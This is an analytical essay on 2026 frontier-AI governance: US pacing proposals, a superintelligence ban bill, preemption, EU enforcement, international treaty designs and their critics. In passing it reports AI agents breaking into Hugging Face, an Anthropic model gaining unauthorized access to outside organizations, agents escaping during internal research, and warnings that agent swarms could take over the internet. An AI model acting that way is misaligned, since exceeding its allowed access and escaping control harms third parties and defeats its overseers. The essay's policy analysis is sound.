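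His other three principles are evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit could be a waiting period before a company uses a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days.

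Amodei had considered pacing the whole industry by limiting the computing power that companies spend on research into new capabilities. He now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. Parekh writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026) that combining this principle with mandatory testing comes close to a license to train. A developer could not build a more capable model until an agency was satisfied with its safeguards, even if the danger was not imminent.

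### A ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would ban superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

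Amodei would let a company build a more powerful model once it had shown that the model was safe enough. Sanders and Casar would forbid superintelligence altogether, so their bill is a pause and a limit on capability rather than a minimum safety standard. The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether anyone could now show that a superintelligent system is safe. If no one can, a safety test for such a system would be either impossible to pass or worthless. A ban also spares officials from judging a developer's arguments about a system that may be more capable than they are.

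It is hard to decide what a ban should cover. A list of precursor traits has to be broad enough to stop companies before they reach superintelligence, but the broader it is, the more existing products it bans. The magazine Reason made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It also reported that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement alone, a priority for the next Congress.

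Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Democrats would try to regulate AI but that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with the Democrats. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so a strict federal law is unlikely before 2029 unless President Trump or many Republicans change their minds.

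### Should federal law override state law?

Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is called preemption. The best argument for preempting state laws on frontier AI is that a model is a national product. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting an incident, and a company could eventually face dozens of such differences. Without preemption, a few large states would in effect regulate the whole country. Another argument is that only the federal government has the classified knowledge to test a model for nuclear or biological dangers.

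This argument is much stronger when Congress has passed a standard of its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to block state AI laws for ten years without replacing them with federal rules, and the Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the one President Trump signed that December directed federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal funding.

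Amodei opposed the 2025 attempt and now argues that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, which states could exceed on most subjects. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. He would let Congress override state rules on matters such as deepfakes and content labels, but for frontier safety he would accept at most an override that covers only what the federal law itself regulates.

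That compromise would address much of the industry's complaint. Congress could set one form and one deadline for reporting incidents while leaving states free to demand stronger safeguards. Companies would still face different safety requirements in different states, but a developer that met the strictest ones could usually sell the same model everywhere. A broad override would be riskier because, if Congress passed a weak standard and took years to revise it, states couldn't impose stronger rules in the meantime.

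### Enforcement so far

The Commission's first case concerns the Hugging Face break-in and a second incident from the summer of 2026, in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The companies could have declined to supply more under a voluntary scheme, but the AI Act allows fines for refusing.

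Stanciuc (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies.

The case may depend on whether the Act covers testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they go on the market, and some lawyers say the Act therefore doesn't cover either incident. The opposing argument relies on Article 55, which requires providers to reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development". On that reading, a company that let its agents escape during internal research had failed to assess the risks properly. If the narrower reading is right, Europe's strictest AI law doesn't apply to the stage when the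 year's most serious accidents happened.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A court that rules on that allegation will have to consider how good the safeguards should have been, which SB 53 lets each developer set in its own framework. A ruling against OpenAI could therefore raise the minimum for every developer that might face a similar suit, but one could take years.

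It is too early to say whether any of these laws deters a company from cutting safeguards. The Commission has had its powers for only four months. Christoph notes that under an earlier law on large online platforms, it opened several cases quickly but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks those cases still made platforms take the law more seriously, but he warns that the AI Office is short of staff. A study by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If the office can evaluate only a few models a year, companies will expect it to miss most violations, and large maximum fines will deter them less.

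### Slow laws and fast models

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later. Even the sponsors of the state laws expect AI to advance faster than governments can act.

Some laws take effect sooner. SB 53 did so about three months after Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. Legislators can also write the general duty into law and let an agency update the details. The Commission, for instance, can change the 10^25 threshold without a new act, and experts wrote the Code of Practice while the Act was taking effect. A regulator with this authority can respond to a new danger in months. That is still slower than OpenAI, which built a new monitoring system in 11 days, so a law works better if it sets the result a company must achieve and lets the company's engineers choose the method.

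### Companies beyond the border

A national law can reach foreign companies that want to sell in the country. The AI Act applies to American developers because they offer their models in Europe, and the AI Office sent its first requests for information to leading providers around the world. This works less well for open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything, and hardly at all for a developer that uses its best models only in its own country.

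Supporters of domestic rules have two answers to the worry that China would use the time to catch up. Amodei would combine the rules with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection of model weights. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. They suggest that it may be good to start with domestic regulation and then extend it to other countries.

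National law might be enough for minimum safety rules that delay each model by a few weeks, but it would not be enough for the slowdown that Lifland and his colleagues think necessary. In his response to Amodei's November essay, Lifland wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries would probably have to slow down together.

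## The case for an international agreement with its own institutions

A national law can hold every developer in one country to the same minimum while developers elsewhere keep racing. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, and that if China stopped too, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence built with current methods as a threat to human survival.

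Even modest minimum rules, which would delay AI development far less than a halt, leave gaps if they apply in only one country. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, that determined governments can steal models, and that people abroad can use many models online. Someone could design a pathogen with a model from a country with no safety rules, then release the pathogen in a country with strict ones. Governments that compete for AI companies also have a reason to keep their rules weak.

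### Why a declaration would not be enough

Supporters of a stronger agreement want an organization with its own staff, budget and right to inspect. They argue that if governments only declared that they would all apply the same minimum, the declaration would soon go out of date and nobody would check compliance. Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing power, so a computing-power threshold that covers every dangerous model this year may miss some next year. A permanent staff can revise the threshold without new negotiations between governments.

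An outside inspection is also more convincing than a government's word about its own companies. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared the agency's visits to an elevator company's regular checks. People would trust an elevator less if only the building's owner had inspected it.

Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance are the most likely to achieve their aims, and they built their own proposal around trade.

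### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, while each country continued to regulate its own companies. Governments would first agree on minimum standards, with advice from companies and outside experts. Each country would then write the standards into law and assign a regulator to enforce them. Finally, the organization would audit each country, checking its laws and whether its regulator could make companies obey them.

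The standards might require three kinds of license. A developer would need one for any model trained with more than, say, 10^24 computing operations, and would have to describe the data, methods and hardware to its regulator beforehand. Companies that train models on a large scale would need a license to operate, and so would data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers could not rent chips to unlicensed developers and would have to report customers who were training frontier models.

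If a country failed its audit, certified countries would refuse to import any product whose supply chain included AI from that country, and could refuse to sell it specialized chips. Countries that never joined would be treated the same way, so any country that wanted to sell AI abroad would have a reason to join. Countries without enough experts could ask the organization to monitor their companies.

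The proposal borrows from aviation. A United Nations agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that oversight falls short.

Governments often hesitate to punish a violator because they lose trade as well. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification, so that a country that kept buying from a violator would risk losing its own certification. Governments would then have to act together to avoid punishing a violator, rather than to punish one. But if a few key markets left the agreement, other countries could follow one after another.

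Exclusion is also a weaker threat to the countries where it matters most, the United States and China, because their large home markets leave them with less to lose than most. A country whose AI companies earn 40 percent of their revenue in certified markets could hardly afford exclusion, but one whose companies earn 5 percent there might accept it.

### An inspection agency on the nuclear model

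In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body that would inspect the most advanced AI projects, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also supported such a body, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). That paper drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the IAEA checks the declarations. Scher and colleagues report that the IAEA monitors more than 700 facilities with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. If a member's intelligence service finds signs of an undeclared site, the agency can ask for a special inspection, as it did in North Korea.

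An AI agency on this model would require governments to declare large data centers and training runs and to admit inspectors. If inspectors found a hidden site, or a training run that did not match its declaration, the agency would refer the case to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions or authorize force. The agency would have no right to inspect countries that did not join, though the Council could still act against them.

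Trager and colleagues think this process would be too slow and too political for AI. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, can each veto action by the Security Council. The comparison is also weak because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons. A close copy for AI would inspect every country except those with the most advanced models.

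Inspectors could also learn secrets. A training method that makes a model ten times cheaper to build may be simple enough for an inspector to remember. Trager and colleagues write that countries are thought to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear technology. The agency has since made staff sign nondisclosure agreements and limited who can see sensitive intelligence. Trager and colleagues expect such measures to help only in some cases, which is one reason they would leave inspections to national regulators.

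### A joint international laboratory

Governments could instead build advanced AI together, much as European countries pooled their particle physics research at CERN. Trager and colleagues describe two versions. One would bring research on more capable AI into a single place, so that members would take fewer risks to beat each other. The other would do safety research that companies neglect.

In both versions, members would contribute money, staff and computing power. Neither includes monitoring or penalties, and nothing would stop outsiders, or the members' own companies, from carrying on as before. Such a laboratory could therefore become another competitor in the race.

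An international institution could end the race to build advanced AI only if its members shut down competing projects. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member governments would ban all other advanced projects. The proposal does not explain in detail how governments would enforce the ban, which is the hardest part if a country able to build advanced AI refuses to join.

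A single team with a monopoly would have no rivals to beat and so no reason to skimp on safety, though it could still make an honest mistake.

### A treaty that limits training

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI goes well beyond a minimum standard. It would halt progress toward superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its limits depend on how many computing operations a developer uses to train a model:

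- Below 10^22 operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must submit its code and data, use only approved methods and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal, except where the treaty's technical body makes an exception for something it considers safe, such as medical technology.

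The treaty would therefore ban models at about the size for which Trager and colleagues suggest requiring a license. The treaty's computation limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk, and a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, was trained with three times as much computation as the treaty would allow.

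Countries would have 120 days to place any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so training a banned model on an unmonitored cluster would be impractical. Whether inspectors could reliably tell what the declared chips were doing is a separate technical question.

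A limit on computing power would not stay effective on its own. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (log 100 / log 3). Anyone with 16 H100s could then train, in a week, a model as capable as one that needs 10^24 operations today. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea".

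The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would act only by consensus and provide the budget. A technical body would handle inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

If the council had credible evidence of a secret project, it could order an inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. It could order up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

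The council could respond to a violation by demanding closer monitoring, making the country give up chips or calling for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment, and the other members would agree not to retaliate. Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and they would face the same attacks if they tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

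Such severe measures need a strong justification. MIRI's case for a treaty also appears in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into separate claims. It finds much less support for the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now.

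Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more intrusive inspections.

That point may already have passed. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. In September Amodei wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. An agreement signed now would probably need stronger controls than those in the 2025 draft.

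### What people in the industry asked for in 2026

Three appeals for coordination came from inside AI companies in 2026, and none asked for an institution as powerful as the one MIRI proposed. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, published an essay on AI that improves itself. They wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Quartz reported that they thought a credible slowdown would require several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped.

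They also said this would be difficult because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a company that secretly kept going could take the lead. For the moment, Anthropic promised only to hold discussions with governments, researchers, civil society and other companies, and to publish the results. The Next Web noted that a real pause would also need rules on what would start or end it and who would oversee it, but the essay left those rules to be worked out.

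The "Pacing the Frontier" statement followed on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. It warns that AI research could soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. It defers the decision on whether and when to slow down.

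That restraint helped the statement attract senior signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted a third party's support if the time came to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories were still a small minority of employees. A count in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), using staff numbers from LinkedIn, put them at 9.8 percent at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. The statement suggested that extra time could go into security measures and oversight. Soares, who leads MIRI, thought this too mild and argued that neither would constrain a superintelligent system that was improving itself.

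Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out a plan with three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside assessors such as METR get continuing, employee-like access to each frontier company. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge whether its models and training methods are safe.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
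- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require them at other frontier companies. Coordination among democracies would need government support, partly because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. He left the terms of a global agreement open. The steps need not happen strictly in order, but he thought time was short. He feared that if AI kept improving without better safeguards, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

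The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticizes Amodei's preference for starting with democracies. It argues that a closed group of countries would struggle to verify what other countries were doing or to win their acceptance, and that a weapon designed with AI could harm members and non-members alike. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, would start with the United States and China and expect others to follow, which is also the approach in MIRI's draft.

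Democracies might agree sooner on their own because they trust each other more. But their agreement would leave out China, the rival that American companies most often cite as their reason for not slowing down.

### Speed, coverage and power

| | How it could start | Whom it would cover | Who would hold power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certification | A few large markets adopt common rules | Civilian AI in countries that want to trade with members | National governments, advised by an auditor |
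| Inspection agency | Governments sign a treaty and recruit inspectors | Countries that accept inspections | The agency and the Security Council |
| Joint laboratory | Members share money, staff and computing power | Members, and outside projects only if governments ban them | The laboratory's managers and member governments |
| Training treaty | The United States and China agree first | Every country, including those that refuse to sign | The United States and China |

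Certification could probably start soonest, because a few governments could write matching trade rules without waiting for the rest. Trager and colleagues wanted countries to settle the organization's structure within six months of a summit, though they expected the technical standards to take longer. More than three years later, no such organization exists.

Certification also leaves a large gap because it excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for military or intelligence use. A government could escape the rules by moving its most advanced project into the armed forces. MIRI's treaty would cover those projects too, so each government would have to let a rival check some of its most sensitive facilities.

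MIRI's draft includes a more gradual route. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then notify each other of large training runs before starting them, and test ways of checking chips before accepting binding limits. These early steps would require little of either country and could help build trust, but neither would have to slow its AI development yet.

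### Could a strong institution be misused?

Whoever controls an organization that can inspect data centers and disable chips could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse several parts of their plan, including the central control of chips and the tracking of researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that without an agreement, a private company would build superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. An agreement would give countries time to decide who should control superintelligence. In the meantime, narrow legal powers and public reporting could limit abuse.

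This reply holds only if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. Anyone who doubts that it is close will find the treaty's powers much harder to justify. The comparison is also little help in judging modest minimum safety rules, which would not prevent superintelligence or require the power to bomb data centers.

The draft protects its two leading members, the United States and China, from each other. The council can act only if both agree, which also lets either country block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that each country could also install switches in the other's chip clusters that would shut the clusters down permanently. Other countries have much less protection. They may propose amendments but cannot vote on them, so the United States and China could together tighten everyone else's obligations. A council with more members would spread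 that power, though each new veto would make it harder for the council to act.

Certification carries less risk of abuse because the organization could not switch off chips or punish anyone. If its board denied a country certification for political reasons, other governments could ignore the decision and keep trading with that country. But they could not do this and stay certified if certification required them to enforce the board's decisions, as Trager and colleagues suggest. That requirement would stop governments from protecting violators, but it would also make it harder for them to protect a country that had done nothing wrong.

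## The case against a shared floor

Critics of the treaty proposals fear what a powerful international agency might do. Some critics of a shared floor are more afraid of the largest developers, because those companies are helping to write the rules. Others see no need for new rules.

### Rules that only large companies can afford

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI systems for banks, telecommunications networks and defense ministries. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei urged rivals to coordinate on safety, Gomez published a reply, Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He argued that a few dominant companies wanted to bend competition law so that they could set global safety standards and decide how fast the technology advances, an arrangement he called "a cartel by any other name."

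One of his precedents is credit rating. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission gave three agencies official status for rating bonds and, Gomez writes, never published criteria by which others could earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities. The precedent applies most directly to auditors, because the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would decide who is qualified to audit AI companies, and vague criteria could similarly restrict the work to a few firms. The Authority could avoid much of that danger by publishing its criteria and accepting anyone who meets them.

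Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, argues in *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complex compliance rules. His analogy is a drug industry in which the makers of new medicines design the approval process for generics.

Miller gives no figures, but a fixed cost does weigh more heavily on a small company, and a start-up might not be able to pay it. If testing and paperwork cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.05 percent for one earning $20 billion.

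Most of the proposals would exempt the start-up. California's main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and Hassabis would exempt any model that scores below the thresholds set by the body he proposes. But an exemption based on revenue can miss a dangerous model built by a company with few sales. Testing every sufficiently capable model and charging developers according to their size would be safer. A levy of 0.1 percent of revenue would raise $20.5 million from the two companies above, enough to test both, and the smaller one would pay only $500,000.

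Exemptions and levies help developers of open-weight models less. Anyone who downloads such a model can try to remove its safeguards, so it might fail a test that a closed model passes, however much its developer spends. Supporters of a floor can reply that if a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the danger is the same whoever built it. That justifies testing the most capable open models, but not restricting the rest. The big companies are also not united against open models. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that in July the biggest AI companies, except Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, supporting open models.

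In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that the companies could hold a cartel together, because Mark Zuckerberg wants no part of one and technology executives are used to cutthroat competition. But companies too competitive to run a cartel may also be too competitive to keep a voluntary safety agreement.

The Trump administration has accused the companies of seeking an antitrust exemption to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes the president asking when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". These criticisms are hard to reconcile, because a rule that ruined the companies asking for it would do little to protect them from competitors.

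### The lead over China

President Trump's main argument is about competition with China. On 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead and that "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also thought winning would help address the technology's risks. The next day he wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

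This argument doesn't depend on his claim that the dangers are a hoax. If the most capable AI brings military and economic dominance, the country that builds it first will decide how the world uses it. A careful country that comes second may have little say over the safeguards on the leading system, so it would have given up its influence without making anyone safer.

The harm a floor would do depends on the size of the American lead and on what the floor delays. President Trump put the lead at about a year, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if American companies stopped. Neither figure is a direct measurement of current models, and the true gap could be smaller.

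Suppose that developers in both countries produce a new generation of models every four months. If a required one-month test delays only the release, the Americans lose one month in total, because they can work on the next generation during the test. If the rule also delays work on the next generation, they lose another month with each generation.

| American lead today | Lead if each release waits a month | Time until the lead is gone if each generation takes a month longer |
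| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 11 months | 5 years |
| 6 months | 5 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 months | 1 month | 10 months |

With a lead of a year, the United States could easily stay ahead while requiring a release test, and could follow the stricter rule for some time before losing its lead. President Trump's own estimate therefore weakens his argument. With a lead of two months, even the release test would use up half of it, and the stricter rule would put China ahead within a year. With no lead, American rules alone could not keep the most advanced models under safeguards, and success would depend on whether China adopted similar rules.

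The table is based on the assumption that American rules would not slow Chinese developers, though Lifland and his colleagues expect they would. The tighter chip export controls that Amodei favors might also protect the lead, but Miller argues that the 2022 controls led Beijing to spend billions of dollars on its own chip industry.

Amodei responds to arguments like the president's by saying that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up "relatively little strategic advantage", as Huamani and Chan reported. He compared such a slowdown to Cold War treaties that limited missiles but left each side able to deter the other. Unlike those treaties, though, a purely American rule would bind only one side. Altman answered that no competitive pressure on the United States "should justify recklessness".

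Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, notes that the companies asking to slow down build most of the frontier models the United States is relying on in its race with China. They have a lot to lose if China overtakes them, so their willingness to slow down suggests that they consider the drawbacks tolerable. But that willingness is weaker evidence than it looks, because they asked for coordinated limits that would also hold back their American rivals.

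President Trump was also answering a question about slowing down or regulating the whole industry, and he still said "we can put guardrails". Sixteen days later he praised the companies for signing the White House Accord. The China argument is much stronger against a long pause than against a minimum standard of testing and security.

### Are the dangers overstated?

Huang rejects the premise that AI is dangerous enough to need special rules. He said in a CBS interview that there was "a 0% chance" that the world would end in 2030 (quoted in Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He thinks safety is mainly an engineering problem, so companies should put their engineers to work on safety and verification instead of frightening the public. He also thinks governments should first hold companies accountable under existing laws. "We don’t need any new laws. We don’t need new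 regulations," he told a conference in September (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

If he is right, a floor built around extreme scenarios would divert skilled people from work on ordinary failures that are already hurting customers. Existing law can also do more than its critics sometimes admit. California, for example, was able to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in without waiting for a federal AI law.

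But a floor can be worthwhile even if AI has no chance of ending the world. Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage to the internet. Suppose a floor costs the industry $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack. It pays for itself if that chance would otherwise be above 1 percent. At 5 percent the floor is worth five times its cost, and at 0.1 percent it is worth a tenth of its cost. Huang's case therefore holds only if every kind of severe harm is very unlikely, including the kind of hacking that AI agents have already done on a smaller scale.

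Huang does not go that far. He told CBS that concerns about safety were legitimate and that AI companies should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." In August he had said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). By late September he was saying that if the labs insist nobody can control their products, "we have to shut the labs down" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

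Shutting down a lab is harsher than anything in the proposed floors. It would also punish honesty, since a company could avoid closure by hiding that it had lost control. Outside testing would make the decision to close a lab depend less on what the company admits.

Huang suspects the AI companies of "ulterior reasons" for their warnings. His company, Nvidia, has a financial interest too, because it sells the chips needed for a faster build-out. Neither side's motives are evidence of how large the risks are.

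### Rules that come too early

A rule can also do harm if lawmakers write it before anyone knows what works. Anthropic's early requirement for full testing every three months was badly designed, but the company could fix it because the rule was its own. If that interval had been law, every developer might have had to keep running hurried tests until the legislature changed it. A company that found a better method would have had to use both or wait for permission to switch.

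This objection is strong against rules that prescribe particular capability tests, because those tests quickly become outdated as models improve. It is much weaker against duties to report serious incidents, protect model weights and shield whistleblowers, which do not depend on the immature science of testing. Incident reports would also help researchers develop better tests. Lawmakers could make testing requirements expire unless a regulator reviews and renews them.

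The minimum may also become the most that anyone does. If every model that meets the standard gets the same certificate, customers may stop rewarding the company that does more. Its managers will then find extra safeguards harder to justify, especially if courts treat compliance as proof of reasonable care.

Whether this would make a floor useless depends on how strict it is. Suppose one company's practices carry a 4 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe and another's carry 1 percent, for a combined risk of about 5 percent. If a law limits each company to 2 percent and the careful company changes nothing, the combined risk falls to about 3 percent. If the careful company relaxes to the limit, the combined risk still falls, to about 4 percent. But if the law allows 3 percent and both companies settle there, the combined risk rises to almost 6 percent, which is worse than having no law. If every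 company treats the floor as a target, it has to be stricter than the average of their previous practices to reduce the combined risk.

So far the leading companies have not limited themselves to the legal minimum. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, although California's law, which was already in force, required neither. But both decisions came during a year of accidents and intense public attention, and companies may do less once that attention fades.

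### A floor drafted by the industry

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks the proposed floor is too weak and that the industry should not be drafting it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei probably means what he says, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it. He notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic listed its shares two months later, while OpenAI had said it would hold off on going public in 2026 as it continued its safety work.

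His most detailed criticism concerns embedded evaluators. He asks who would pay them, and how much. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator earning a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work in the same office would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose false accounts it had approved. He also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

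METR's public disagreement with Anthropic in August suggests that it is more independent than Gyges allows. But METR could review the evidence only because Anthropic had given it access, and it had no power to make the company act on its view.

Karpf is less convincing when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei had already proposed in June that the government be able to block a dangerous model's release. The criticism fits the White House Accord better, since each company that signed it will hire its own auditor and no regulator can penalize a company that ignores the auditor's findings.

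Karpf agrees with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could enforce existing rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for harm. Huang also wants to start with existing law but sees it as a reason not to pass new rules, whereas Karpf wants the government to stop leaving the job to the companies.

### Any floor, or this floor?

Only some of these objections would apply to a floor that an independent public body wrote and enforced. President Trump's argument about China would apply, because a delay has the same effect whoever orders it. Huang's would too, because a public body can also spend money on the wrong risks. The worry about immature methods would also apply.

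Gomez and Karpf object mainly to who is in charge. Gomez writes that "AI needs guardrails" and that the dispute is over who writes them. In June he told Fortune (2026) that government leaders and AI executives at a G7 meeting had largely agreed that democracies needed to coordinate on standards. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, but even they propose a way to structure safety talks.

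Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests a compromise in which governments would accept the companies' offer to help write common standards, but would also involve officials and civil society and make the standards enforceable. This would address much of Karpf's complaint, provided the companies could not outvote everyone else.

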